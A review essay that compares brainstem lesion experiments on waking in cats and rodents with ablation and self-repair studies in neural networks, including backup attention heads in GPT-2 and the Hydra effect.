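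### The same damage in one operation or two

The deficit after a brainstem lesion can depend on whether the tissue is removed all at once or in stages, not only on which cells are missing. In 1959 Adametz made large lesions of the rostral reticular formation in cats. Cats that lost the tissue in a single operation fell into a prolonged coma, whereas cats that lost it in stages, with weeks in between, did not.

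Denoyer and colleagues (1991), in *Neurotoxic lesion of the mesencephalic reticular formation and/or the posterior hypothalamus*, made a similar comparison by injecting the cell-body toxin ibotenic acid into the midbrain reticular formation, the posterior hypothalamus or both. Earlier lesion studies had tied waking most closely to these two regions.

| Cells destroyed | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
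| Midbrain reticular formation | Slow EEG for 24 hours, then 8 to 12 hours of increased waking | Normal sleep and waking after the first day |
| Posterior hypothalamus | Low body temperature during the first night; severe hypersomnia once the anaesthetic wore off | Normal amounts of sleep by the third day |
| Both, in one operation | Coma for 2 to 3 days, low body temperature and no EEG activation, even in response to stimulation | Waking returned in both behaviour and EEG from the second week |
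| Both, in two operations (midbrain first) | No coma | Nearly normal sleep and waking from the second day |

The cats with only the midbrain lesion show that, after the first day, waking does not depend on the cells of the midbrain reticular formation. They also moved, ate, drank and regulated their temperature normally. Their slow EEG on the first day is weak evidence that the cells had been keeping the cortex active, because ibotenic acid overstimulates neurons before it kills them and the cats had just been under anaesthetic.

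Destroying both regions at once had a much larger effect than destroying either alone. One explanation is that each region can support waking when the other is missing. But the combined lesion was also larger, so it probably caused more shock, and low body temperature may have deepened the coma. A lesion of equal size elsewhere, in cats kept warm, would help separate these explanations.

The comparison between one operation and two is the most informative, because both groups of cats lost the same cells but only the cats that lost them in one operation became comatose. The absence of those cells therefore cannot fully explain the coma. Perhaps other neurons adapted after the midbrain operation, so that the cats depended less on the hypothalamus by the time they lost it. Or perhaps the shock of the midbrain operation had passed before the second operation, so the two disturbances never coincided.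 The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The cats did not permanently lose the ability to wake after the second operation, and neither did the cats that lost both regions at once, so some other tissue must be able to support waking. This rules out a simpler account in which either region is enough for waking and no other tissue can replace them.

Denoyer and colleagues looked for that support by giving cats with both lesions alpha-methyl-p-tyrosine, which blocks the production of catecholamines such as noradrenaline and dopamine. Waking fell sharply and REM sleep rose moderately, so waking in these cats depended on catecholamines. Showing that catecholamine neurons had taken over from the lost cells would also require the same dose to reduce waking much less in intact cats. Otherwise, the neurons might have been doing only what they did before the lesions.

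The paper's title states that these lesions do not alter waking. This is true of the cats' final state but not of the first days after the lesions, when one group was comatose.

### What recovery implies about the lost part

The psychologist Donald Hebb argued that the patient with the fewest symptoms after a known surgical removal shows its effect most accurately. Forgays quotes this with approval. Other patients may have additional damage or complications, so their symptoms may have little to do with the missing tissue.

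Hebb's rule is a good test of whether cells are necessary, since waking does not require a group of cells if even one cat wakes normally without them. But it is a poor test of how much those cells contribute in an intact cat. Someone whose car breaks down may still get to work on time by bus, even though they had always driven before. In the same way, midbrain reticular cells may normally do much to keep a cat awake, even though a cat can stay awake without them.

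Recovery also does not prove that another part of the brain took over the lost function. Forgays criticises the common assumption behind this inference, which is that the function depended wholly on the injured part. If the deficit came from shock in healthy tissue, that tissue resumed the function it had performed before the injury.

### Backup heads in a language model

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found compensation in GPT-2 small while tracing how it completes two-name sentences like Xu's, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, attend to that name and copy it to the output. Over 100,000 examples, the right name's score exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average.

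Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers together. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was right. They expected a large loss, but the gap between the two scores fell by only 5%.

They searched the damaged model for heads that now acted directly on the output, and found others performing the name movers' function. They called the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had mostly followed the repeated name, so only some of them looked like spare copies.

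The researchers suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step so that a network learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled out dropout as a general explanation. They found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

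### Direct and total effects

To measure self-repair, a researcher needs to know both what a part adds to the output and how the output changes when that part is removed. Suppose three parts contribute 3, 1 and 1 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 5. Removing the first part causes the second part's contribution to rise from 1 to 3. The score is then 3 + 1 = 4, a fall of only 1, although the removed part had contributed 3.

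The fall of 1 is the total effect of the ablation. The loss of 3 is the direct effect, which is what the score would have lost if every other part had kept its original output. Self-repair is the difference:

*self-repair = change in the score − change in the ablated part's direct contribution*

Here it is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the second part made up for two-thirds of the loss. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would rate the first part no higher than the third, whose removal also lowers the score by 1 if nothing compensates for it.

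McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of ablating attention layers, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts. In most layers, ablation usually did less harm than losing the layer's direct contribution alone would do, although it should do at least as much because it can also disrupt later layers.

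McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of a network can compensate for an ablated layer, though usually not fully. They named this the Hydra effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score on average.

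Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair extends beyond narrow tasks and the ablation of whole layers. They ablated single attention heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, from almost no compensation to enough to raise the correct token's score above its original level.

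This noise makes it hard to correct an ablation result by a fixed percentage. Rushing and Nanda think that searches for the parts involved in a task can often still work despite self-repair, because the most important heads matter so much more than the rest that they rank at the top even when their importance is greatly underestimated. The results are less reliable near the cutoff, where a search could include one head and exclude another of equal importance merely because the network compensates better for the second.

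### Rescaling by normalisation

Some self-repair occurs even if no other head or neuron changes its output. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores, it normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head whose output agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains.

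If *r* is the original size divided by the new size, Rushing and Nanda show that ablating a head with only normalisation after it has this effect:

*change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct contribution*

Suppose the right token's score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the list shrinks so that *r* is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale makes up for 38% of the loss. The effect is large because the rescaling acts on the whole score, while the head supplied only a small part of it.

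Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They measured this on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and they treat the figure as a rough guide because it depends heavily on how one handles extreme values. Zeroing a head tends to shrink the list more than other ablations do. For the head they examined most closely, *r* was above 1 on every token studied when they zeroed the head, and on about 91% when they used values from other text instead.

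More recent work suggests that normalisation matters less in some settings. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, held the normalisation factor at its original value while ablating GPT-2 small's name-mover heads. The backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling did not cause most of that increase.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 30% estimate, because they replaced a neuron's activity with its value on a statement with the opposite answer, which can reverse the signal without reducing the overall size of the values being normalised.

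### Standby parts and released opposition

Much self-repair may come from parts that were already partly cancelling the ablated part's output, rather than from "backup" parts that stay inactive until needed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, so that together they add 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the input that made the neuron subtract, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other part has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind in the last MLP layer, with different neurons producing the effect on different prompts.

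Ahmad and colleagues argue that this standing opposition explains self-repair more generally. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much later units and directions contributed. Most responses followed a straight line:

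*contribution = b + g × signal*

The signal is 1 in the normal run, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the opposite one. Suppose a later neuron has *b* = 1 and *g* = −2. It contributes −1 in the normal run, 1 when the signal is neutral and 3 when the signal is reversed. The neuron follows the same rule, *b* + *g* × signal, in all three cases, but it would seem to switch from hindering to helping to an experimenter who compared only the normal and neutral runs. A true standby part would stay at its resting level until the signal had weakened past some point.

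Of the 81 later units and directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the main neurons. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at three signal strengths and used them to predict the responses at two held-back strengths. The typical error was 9% of the response range. A sudden switch would fit these results badly, but a gentle curve might also fit, and the evidence comes from four models that did only one task.

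In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the two-name task followed the same rule. Gong and colleagues' measurements also fit a gradual response. The eight backup heads were already active in the intact model, where they contributed a combined 0.57. Their contribution rose to 1.68 after the loss of all three name movers, and the rise was larger when more name movers were missing. The gap between the two names' scores fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

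Reduced suppression can compensate for damage only up to a point. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed from the model Pythia-410M, one at a time, ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text. As the damage grew, other heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less. By the tenth removal they had almost stopped, so reducing their suppression further could compensate for little more.

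Neighbouring layers often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had just added. The pattern was absent early in training. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often added some of it back.

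GPT-2 has the best-known backup heads but does not show this pattern between layers, so the pattern can't explain every case of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that the next layer's boost might have a separate cause, because removing a whole contribution creates activity that doesn't normally occur in the model.

### Testing whether the backups carry the function

Lashley removed the remaining cortex to see whether any of it had taken over the lost function. Gong and colleagues did the equivalent in GPT-2 small, with a control that brain experiments often lack. They ablated each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A head that is always important doesn't rank highly, because its effect is large both times.

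The ranking placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact network did so 67% of the time. Gong and colleagues also removed sets of three other heads whose loss hurt task performance by a similar amount, and the known backups then ranked no higher than chance. The result therefore depended on losing the name movers in particular, rather than on damage in general.

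Gong and colleagues also blocked the compensation directly. They ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads' outputs at their values in the intact model, and the gap between the names' scores fell by a further 0.57. This shows the change in the backups' outputs was helping to preserve the right answer.

Destroying a cat's midbrain cells while holding every other neuron at its earlier activity would settle many arguments about arousal, but no experimenter can do this. Waiting longer to test the cat lets surgical shock fade but also gives the cat more time to relearn. A network researcher can avoid this trade-off because self-repair in a network is complete within a single run.

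### Fixed weights and retraining

Self-repair in a neural network is immediate and repeatable because the weights do not change. A brain recovers over days or months, by which time the surviving tissue may have changed permanently.

A network with fixed weights cannot reproduce the difference between damage done in one operation and the same damage done in two. Ablating part A and later part B gives the same result as ablating both together, because nothing else in the network changes in between. To imitate a cat with staged lesions, a researcher would have to let the network learn between the ablations.

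Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested recovery from damage in VGG-19, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They removed a quarter of the filters, the units that detect visual patterns, from one of the two layers where damage did the most harm. They then retrained the network on its original images. After one pass through the images, its top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right category was among its five highest-ranked answers, was within one percentage point of the original.

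After repeated rounds of damage and retraining, with about 80% of the layer's filters gone, accuracy still recovered to within 4 points. This resembles Adametz's staged lesions, but the experiment had no comparison network that lost all those filters at once, so it does not show that staging the damage helped.

Retraining is a better model of relearning than of the passing of shock, because it changes the weights by training the network on the task with the right answers. Successful retraining shows that the remaining parts can learn the function, but not that they performed it before the damage. An intact VGG-19 may have relied heavily on the lost filters, just as an intact cat may rely on cells that it can later do without.

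Recovery also depends on which connections can change. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) disabled a pathway modelled on the cerebellum and retrained only the final step that turns the network's activity into answers. Performance partly recovered at some difficulty levels of one memory task, but mostly stayed close to chance on a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even. Disabling the pathway therefore did more than change the network's activity in a way that retraining the final step could correct.

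A retrained network can rebuild its original mechanism if the parts are still there. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that training a language model on corrupted examples disrupted the heads it used for a task, and that the same heads regained their former roles after retraining on clean examples. Dead neurons cannot recover this way, and *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) imitates brain damage more closely because it froze the damaged parts of a language model during retraining, so only the undamaged parts could learn.

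## Functions shared among many parts

A cat may sleep and wake normally after an experimenter kills one group of its brainstem cells. The group may have played no part in keeping the cat awake, or it may have been one of several groups that can each do so without the others. The second possibility is called redundancy. Unlike compensation, it requires no change in the surviving cells, because they already supported the function before the damage.

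Many groups of cells could share control of waking. The upper brainstem contains cells that release noradrenaline, serotonin, dopamine, acetylcholine and glutamate, and the hypothalamus, just in front of it, contains cells that release histamine and orexin. A transection between the brainstem and the forebrain disconnects many of these groups at once and causes coma. Removing one group at a time has much weaker effects.

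### Silencing one kind of cell at a time

The histamine results below come from *Genetic lesioning of histamine neurons increases sleep–wake fragmentation* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2019), and the others come from the review by Grady and colleagues.

| Messenger and location | Intervention | Effect on waking |
|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline, locus coeruleus | Silencing with light | Small fall, only in the dark period |
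| Noradrenaline, whole brain | Deleting a gene needed to make it | No change in one study, 2 hours less per day in another |
| Serotonin, midbrain raphe | Killing the cells | No change in one study, a moderate rise in another |
| Acetylcholine, pedunculopontine nucleus | Silencing | Little or no change |
| Histamine, posterior hypothalamus | Killing about 85% of the cells | No change over 24 hours |
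| Histamine, posterior hypothalamus | Silencing with a designer drug | Non-REM sleep rose from 2.2 to 3.2 hours in a 5-hour period |
| Dopamine, midbrain periaqueductal grey | Killing about 60% of the cells | Fall of about 20% |
| Dopamine, midbrain periaqueductal grey | Silencing with a designer drug | Fall of 35% |
| Dopamine, ventral tegmental area | Silencing with a designer drug | Fall of about 30% |
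| All cells behind a midbrain cut | Transection | Coma and a slow EEG for several days |

None of the selective methods caused coma. Silencing dopamine cells removed about a third of normal waking time, which Grady and colleagues describe as a mild effect, but it is mild only compared with the effect of a transection. That comparison also mixes species, because the classic transections were done in cats and most of the selective experiments in mice.

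The histamine results show that the same cells can look important or unimportant depending on how quickly an animal loses them. Silencing them for a few hours increased sleep, but mice that had lost most of them six weeks earlier were awake for a normal amount of time. Yu and colleagues think the brain compensated during those weeks. The effect of sudden silencing is also uncertain, since Grady and colleagues cite an experiment in which silencing histamine cells with light did not change ordinary waking.

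### Deficits that daily totals hide

Closer study can reveal a deficit even when the total amount of waking is normal. The mice without histamine cells woke up slowly at the start of the night, when mice normally become active. Their waking periods at night averaged 3.7 minutes, compared with 6.2 minutes in control mice.

The deficit was larger when Yu and colleagues gave the mice modafinil, a wake-promoting drug. It kept control mice awake for about 7 hours but lesioned mice for only about 4. Temporarily silencing the histamine cells shortened the drug's effect by a similar amount. Histamine cells therefore help modafinil sustain waking, although a mouse can do without most of them on an ordinary day.

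Noradrenaline also seems to matter more when something disturbs the animal. In *In vivo cell type-specific CRISPR knockdown of dopamine beta hydroxylase*, experimenters disabled noradrenaline production in the locus coeruleus of mice, and the mice spent less of the dark period awake. Bedding that smelled of rat woke all of them, but they soon fell asleep again, while control mice stayed awake.

The clearest example comes from the midbrain reticular formation, the region where Lindsley's burns slowed the EEG. Zhang, Cherasse and colleagues (2025), in *The Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis–Deep Mesencephalic Nucleus Circuit*, studied glutamate-releasing cells in the deep mesencephalic nucleus, which is part of this region. Stimulating these cells with light at 20 pulses per second woke sleeping mice in 0.29 seconds on average. Control mice, whose cells did not respond to light, took 73 seconds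 to wake on their own.

They then killed these cells in other mice, using a virus that makes chosen cells destroy themselves. Over 24 hours the lesioned mice were awake for 636 minutes and the controls for 627, a difference well within normal variation. Total time in REM sleep was also the same, so the cells seemed unnecessary by the usual daily totals, although REM sleep came in fewer, longer episodes.

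Zhang and colleagues tested whether the cells mattered for a particular kind of waking. They stimulated axons that reach the deep midbrain from the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a forebrain region involved in responses to stress and other emotional events, in mice during non-REM sleep. They measured how soon the mice woke and how long they stayed awake.

| Mice | Time until waking | Share of next 3 minutes awake |
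|---|---|---|
| Midbrain cells intact, axons stimulated | 1.3 seconds | 91% |
| Midbrain cells killed, axons stimulated | 38 seconds | 26% |
| Midbrain cells killed, axons insensitive to light | 67 seconds | 19% |

When stimulated, mice with intact cells woke about 65 seconds sooner than the insensitive mice, while lesioned mice woke only about 29 seconds sooner. The lesion removed more than half of the speed-up and about 90% of the extra waking over the next three minutes. The cells are important for this route to waking, but some of the effect must take another route.

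A puff of air also activates these cells, so they may help wake a mouse when something unpleasant happens. Other cells can evidently produce the usual daily amount of wakefulness without them. The experiment doesn't show whether those other cells normally do so or took over after the lesion, because the mice had at least two weeks to recover.

### The arithmetic of shared functions

Suppose that two parts, A and B, together produce an output of 10, and that the output is 0 if both are missing. If either part alone can produce 10, removing just one leaves the output at 10. If both parts are needed, removing either one reduces the output to 0.

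A single lesion can't distinguish a redundant part from an idle one, since removing either costs 0. The Shapley value, which Fakhar and Hilgetag used for this reason, averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added back. Two parts allow two orders, so the formula is:

*Shapley value of A = ½ × (output with A alone − output with neither) + ½ × (output with both − output with B alone)*

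If either part is enough, A's Shapley value is ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 5. If both are needed, it is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 0) = 5. The value is the same even though lesioning A alone has no effect in the first case and abolishes the function in the second.

What separates the two cases is the interaction term, which compares the parts' joint contribution with what each contributes when the other is missing:

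*interaction = output with both − output with A alone − output with B alone*

This version of the formula assumes that the output is 0 when both parts are missing. If either part is enough, the interaction is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. If both are needed, it is 10 − 0 − 0 = +10. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates synergy, where the parts achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone.

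| Arrangement | Loss from removing A | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is idle and B produces 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either part is enough | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| Each part adds 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both parts are needed | 10 | 5 | +10 |

A part can have a positive Shapley value because it is able to do the work, even if the intact system doesn't depend on it. When either part is enough, A's value of 5 comes entirely from the condition in which B is missing, and an intact system would lose nothing without A. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that the value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes.

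Testing every combination of present and absent parts soon becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. Two parts have four combinations, but the 19 neurons in Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network have 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons.

Testing only pairs takes much less computation, since GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs. But if any one of three parts can perform a function, removing any two of them does not impair it. Redundancy can extend even further. Removing all three of the model's name-mover heads together did little harm to its performance.

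The same arithmetic could clarify the dopamine results. Grady and colleagues note that it remains to be seen whether silencing both groups of dopamine cells would have an additive effect. Silencing the groups separately reduced waking by about 30% and 35%. The interaction equals the two separate losses added together, minus the loss from silencing both:

- If silencing both reduces waking by 65%, the interaction is 0 and the groups contribute separately.
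- If it reduces waking by 90%, the interaction is 30 + 35 − 90 = −25, so the groups are partly redundant.
- If it reduces waking by only 35%, the interaction is +30, as it would be if one group acted mainly through the other.

### Killing three groups at once

In *Effects of Saporin-Induced Lesions of Three Arousal Populations*, Blanco-Centurion, Gerashchenko and Shiromani (2007) combined lesions of three arousal groups in rats. They injected versions of the toxin saporin that targeted acetylcholine cells in the basal forebrain, histamine cells in the hypothalamus and noradrenaline cells in the locus coeruleus. Orexin neurons send axons to all three groups, and the team wanted to know whether orexin promotes waking through them.

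Blanco-Centurion and Shiromani (2008), in *Effects of lesions of three downstream targets of orexin/hypocretin neurons*, report that rats with triple lesions lost 89.2% of the acetylcholine cells, 75.4% of the histamine cells and 93.3% of the noradrenaline cells. Three weeks after the lesions, these rats were awake for a normal amount of time each day. They had fewer brief awakenings than control rats, and slept more than them only around the change from light to dark. The two researchers suggest that the three cell groups wake a sleeping brain quickly and switch on attention.

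The result rules out a simple form of redundancy in which any one of the three groups could keep a rat awake but nothing else could. In that case, losing nearly all the cells in all three groups should have caused a severe loss of waking. Either the few surviving cells were enough or other groups can support waking. Three weeks also left time for compensation, and the histamine experiments suggest that compensation can hide an effect that would be obvious on the first day.

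Poor selectivity is less of a problem here than in most lesion studies. Orexin-saporin, the toxin used to kill the histamine cells, also kills neighbouring neurons. If the rats were still awake for a normal amount of time, those neurons probably aren't necessary for that either.

### Two explanations of coma

Transection causes coma, but losing the cells that release any one chemical messenger does not. Grady and colleagues weigh two main explanations for the difference. One is that many groups of cells maintain waking together, so losing any one group has a small or temporary effect and only losing them all causes coma. The other is that waking depends on a small group of upper-brainstem cells whose role nobody has yet tested. On this view, the groups in the table promote waking only in certain circumstances, such as when an animal meets something new or threatening.

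The pattern Grady and colleagues describe is redundancy in the sense used above, although they call the cooperating network "synergistic". The loss is small when groups are disabled separately and large when they are disabled together, which gives a negative interaction. If every group were needed for the others to work, losing any one should cause coma, but the silencing experiments rule that out for the groups tested.

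Proponents of the small group first cite the sharp boundary in the cat brainstem. If waking depended on a broad network, they would expect it to decline gradually as the cut advanced, not collapse within a few millimetres.

A network can also produce a sharp boundary if waking has a threshold. Suppose ten groups each supply 1 unit of drive to the forebrain, and waking requires 4. If the cut is made further and further forward, disconnecting one more group each time, the animal stays awake after losing six groups, which leaves 4 units, but not after losing a seventh. The boundary could be only a few millimetres wide if several groups lie close together, as they do around the border between the pons and midbrain. The sharp boundary is therefore evidence against a network in which each group adds its own share of waking time, but not against one with a threshold.

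The second piece of evidence is that coma-causing lesions in patients share a small area of the upper brainstem. This is harder to explain with a widespread network, because a small lesion should spare most of it. However, comparing patients identifies the tissue their lesions have in common, which may be much smaller than the damage needed to cause coma. If the shared area matters because of the axons passing through it, a small lesion there could also disconnect the whole network.

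The best evidence for the network explanation is the long list of cell groups that an animal can lose without falling into a coma. But the small-group explanation predicts the same result for every group except the essential one, which weakens this evidence. The triple lesion has the same limitation, because it shows only that three of the traditional candidates aren't essential, which is consistent with both explanations.

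Grady and colleagues consider differences between species a less likely explanation, but they raise the possibility that waking in mice doesn't depend on the brainstem at all. If so, silencing mouse cells could not explain why Bremer's cats became comatose. Cutting through the midbrain of mice would test this directly.

Two further experiments would help to decide between the main explanations, provided that the experimenters used a species in which a midbrain cut causes coma:

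- **Silence all the known arousal groups suddenly and together.** If they form a redundant network, the animal should become comatose. If a small unidentified group maintains waking, the animal should stay awake.
- **Silence one candidate group and leave the others active.** If it is the small group, the animal should become impossible to wake. If waking depends on a redundant network, the effect should be modest.

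A recent project, Khanday's *Identification of a novel pontine parabrachial-basal forebrain circuit regulating cortical arousal*, comes close to the second experiment. Khanday studied parabrachial neurons that produce the signalling molecule PACAP. These neurons were much more active in waking than in sleep, and when the researchers temporarily switched them off, the animals rapidly fell asleep. Khanday concludes that the neurons are essential for staying awake. They are therefore a strong candidate for the small group, but sleep is not coma. The important test is whether the animals could still wake while the neurons were off.

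Similarly, large lesions of the posterior hypothalamus cause prolonged sleepiness, but killing its orexin or histamine cells has a much smaller effect. *Supramammillary glutamate neurons are a key node of the arousal system* proposes another group, in the nearby supramammillary nucleus, as a key site for waking. Redundancy between the orexin and histamine cells could also explain the difference, so the search for a missing group needs a combined lesion of the known groups as a control.

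Both explanations might also be partly right. Many groups of cells could keep an animal awake by sending their signals through one small group. Silencing that small group would then cause coma, even though it only passed on signals from a redundant network.

### Features spread over many units

Deleting one unit from a neural network often has little effect, for similar reasons. Millière and Buckner contrast two views of how a brain or network represents a concept. On the older view, a single neuron or small cluster stands for each concept, such as a hypothetical "grandmother cell" that responds only to one's grandmother. On the view that has largely replaced it, called distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns.

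Suppose 100 units each add 0.1 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the network answers correctly if the score is above 5. Deleting one unit lowers the score to 9.9 and deleting 30 lowers it to 7, but the answer is still right either way. Unlike redundant copies, these units don't interact, because each adds 0.1 regardless of which others remain. A researcher who measured the score precisely enough could detect each unit's contribution, but one who measured only accuracy would see no change until half the units were deleted.

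Early neural network researchers often deleted units at random and found that performance declined gradually, which they called graceful degradation. They saw this as a similarity between artificial networks and brains. But a gradual decline in average performance doesn't prove that representations are distributed. If each of 100 concepts had its own unit, deleting 10 units at random would abolish 10 concepts and leave the other 90 intact, lowering average performance by 10%. Distributed representations would instead become slightly weaker for all 100 concepts, so testing each concept separately would distinguish the two cases.

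In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues deleted growing numbers of units from image classifiers. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks that had learned patterns which also held for new images. They also found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor guide to how much deleting it would harm the network. A unit that responds mainly to cats might therefore be easy to interpret but matter little to overall performance.

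In the earlier language model examples, deleting units closely tied to grammar can do far more harm than deleting random ones, but a single unit can matter much less than the direction for the same feature. If deleting one unit does no harm, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

### Features that survive the removal of one direction

Removing a direction can also miss part of a feature, because a network may encode the feature along several directions. Suppose a model represents whether a noun is singular or plural along two perpendicular directions, one that is right for every noun and another that is right for nine nouns out of ten. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations will rely on the first because it is never wrong. If a researcher removes that direction, the model can still use the second, and its grammatical accuracy may hardly change.

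Ravfogel and colleagues designed a method in 2020 that deals with this problem by repeating the removal. As Millière and Buckner explain, iterative nullspace projection works in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, which reads the feature from a weighted sum of the activations.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its direction, and repeat until no classifier can find the feature.
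4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure its performance.

In the example, the second classifier would find the second direction, and the researcher would remove that too. If the model then makes more errors with singular and plural verbs, it was probably using the feature. If its performance still doesn't change, the null result is much stronger than it would be after removing only one direction. But the method removes only information that a linear classifier can read, and the model may encode the feature in a more complicated way.

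Removing more directions increases the risk of collateral damage, so a drop in performance after many removals needs to be compared with the drop after removing the same number of random directions. Changing the feature in a chosen way is a more specific test. In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues used several classifiers to find where the language model BERT encodes whether a word lies inside a relative clause, such as "that the dogs chased" in "the cat that the dogs chased is hungry". They then shifted the activations to indicate wrongly that a word was inside or outside the clause. If the model uses this information to choose between "is" and "are", one shift should increase its errors and the opposite shift should reduce them. Millière and Buckner regard such a pattern as evidence of a causal role, because general damage would probably not improve performance under one shift and worsen it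 under the other.

The order of removal can also mislead researchers about where a function resides. Suppose three interchangeable directions support a feature, and performance drops only after a researcher removes the third. This doesn't show that the feature resides in the third direction, because removing either of the others last would also have caused the drop. Likewise, if a cat stays awake after one lesion and becomes comatose after a second, the second lesion may have destroyed the only remaining support for waking. That support may have been no more important than the first until the first was gone.

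## Opposite effects and the claim that one part inhibits another

Most brainstem lesions shorten waking or leave it unchanged, but a few lengthen it. The cats with midpontine or raphe lesions were awake far more than normal, and textbooks conclude from such results that the lower (caudal) brainstem inhibits the upper (rostral) part. This is a stronger claim than that the lower brainstem contributes to sleep, because it also specifies a mechanism: the lower part reduces the activity of a particular region in front of it.

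### Possible causes of insomnia after a lesion

A cat might stay awake after losing tissue in its lower brainstem for any of these reasons:

- The tissue inhibited the waking region, which is more active without it.
- The tissue excited a sleep-promoting region elsewhere, such as the one von Economo placed towards the front of the hypothalamus, and that region has lost its input.
- The damage irritates nearby cells or puts the cat under stress.
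- The damage changes the cat's body temperature, as may have happened after the raphe lesions.
- The tissue competed with the waking region for control of the forebrain, and the waking region now has no opponent, although neither ever acted on the other.

Suppose the waking region's activity is 10 minus any inhibition it receives. If the lower brainstem directly inhibits this region by 4, the region's activity is 6 in an intact cat and 10 after the lesion. If the lower brainstem instead excites a sleep region in the hypothalamus, which then inhibits the waking region by 4, the waking region's activity is again 6 before the lesion and 10 after. Comparing the cat's waking before and after the lesion therefore can't distinguish these cases.

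In a chain of connections, each inhibitory link reverses the sign of the overall effect, so one such link makes the chain inhibitory and two make it excitatory. If insomnia after a lesion isn't caused by bodily side effects, it suggests that the main route from the lost tissue to waking has an odd number of inhibitory links, but it doesn't show where they are.

Irritation probably doesn't explain the midpontine cats' alertness, because it lasted for days. Body temperature is more plausible, because Jouvet notes that cooling makes a fast EEG more likely in cats with a midbrain cut. But the cut a few millimetres further forward should have disturbed temperature control at least as much, and it produced a slow EEG. The remaining explanations are direct inhibition, an indirect route and competition.

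### Silencing and stimulating the lower brainstem

In 1959 Magni and colleagues, who worked with the Pisa group, used the anaesthetic thiopentone to silence the lower brainstem without cutting it. The vertebral arteries supply this region and join to form the basilar artery, which carries blood further forward. Clamping the basilar artery therefore keeps most of a drug injected into a vertebral artery in the lower brainstem. Thiopentone produced a fast EEG when they injected it this way, but a slow EEG when they injected it into the carotid artery, which supplies the forebrain. Any thiopentone that leaked into the forebrain would have slowed the EEG, so leakage can't explain the fast EEG.

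Cooling gave a similar result in cats with Bremer's lower cut, between the brainstem and the spinal cord. When experimenters cooled the surface of the medulla, the cats woke, as shown by both their EEG and their behaviour. Cooling the surface of the pons, just in front of the medulla, brought on signs of sleep.

Two further experiments in Jouvet's review tested more directly whether the lower brainstem holds back the activating system. If it does, a given electrical stimulus to the reticular formation should have a larger effect once the lower brainstem is gone. A cut in front of the medulla prolonged the EEG activation that such a stimulus produced. After a burn around the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the medulla, the same kind of stimulus produced more activity in the nerves that control the pupil.

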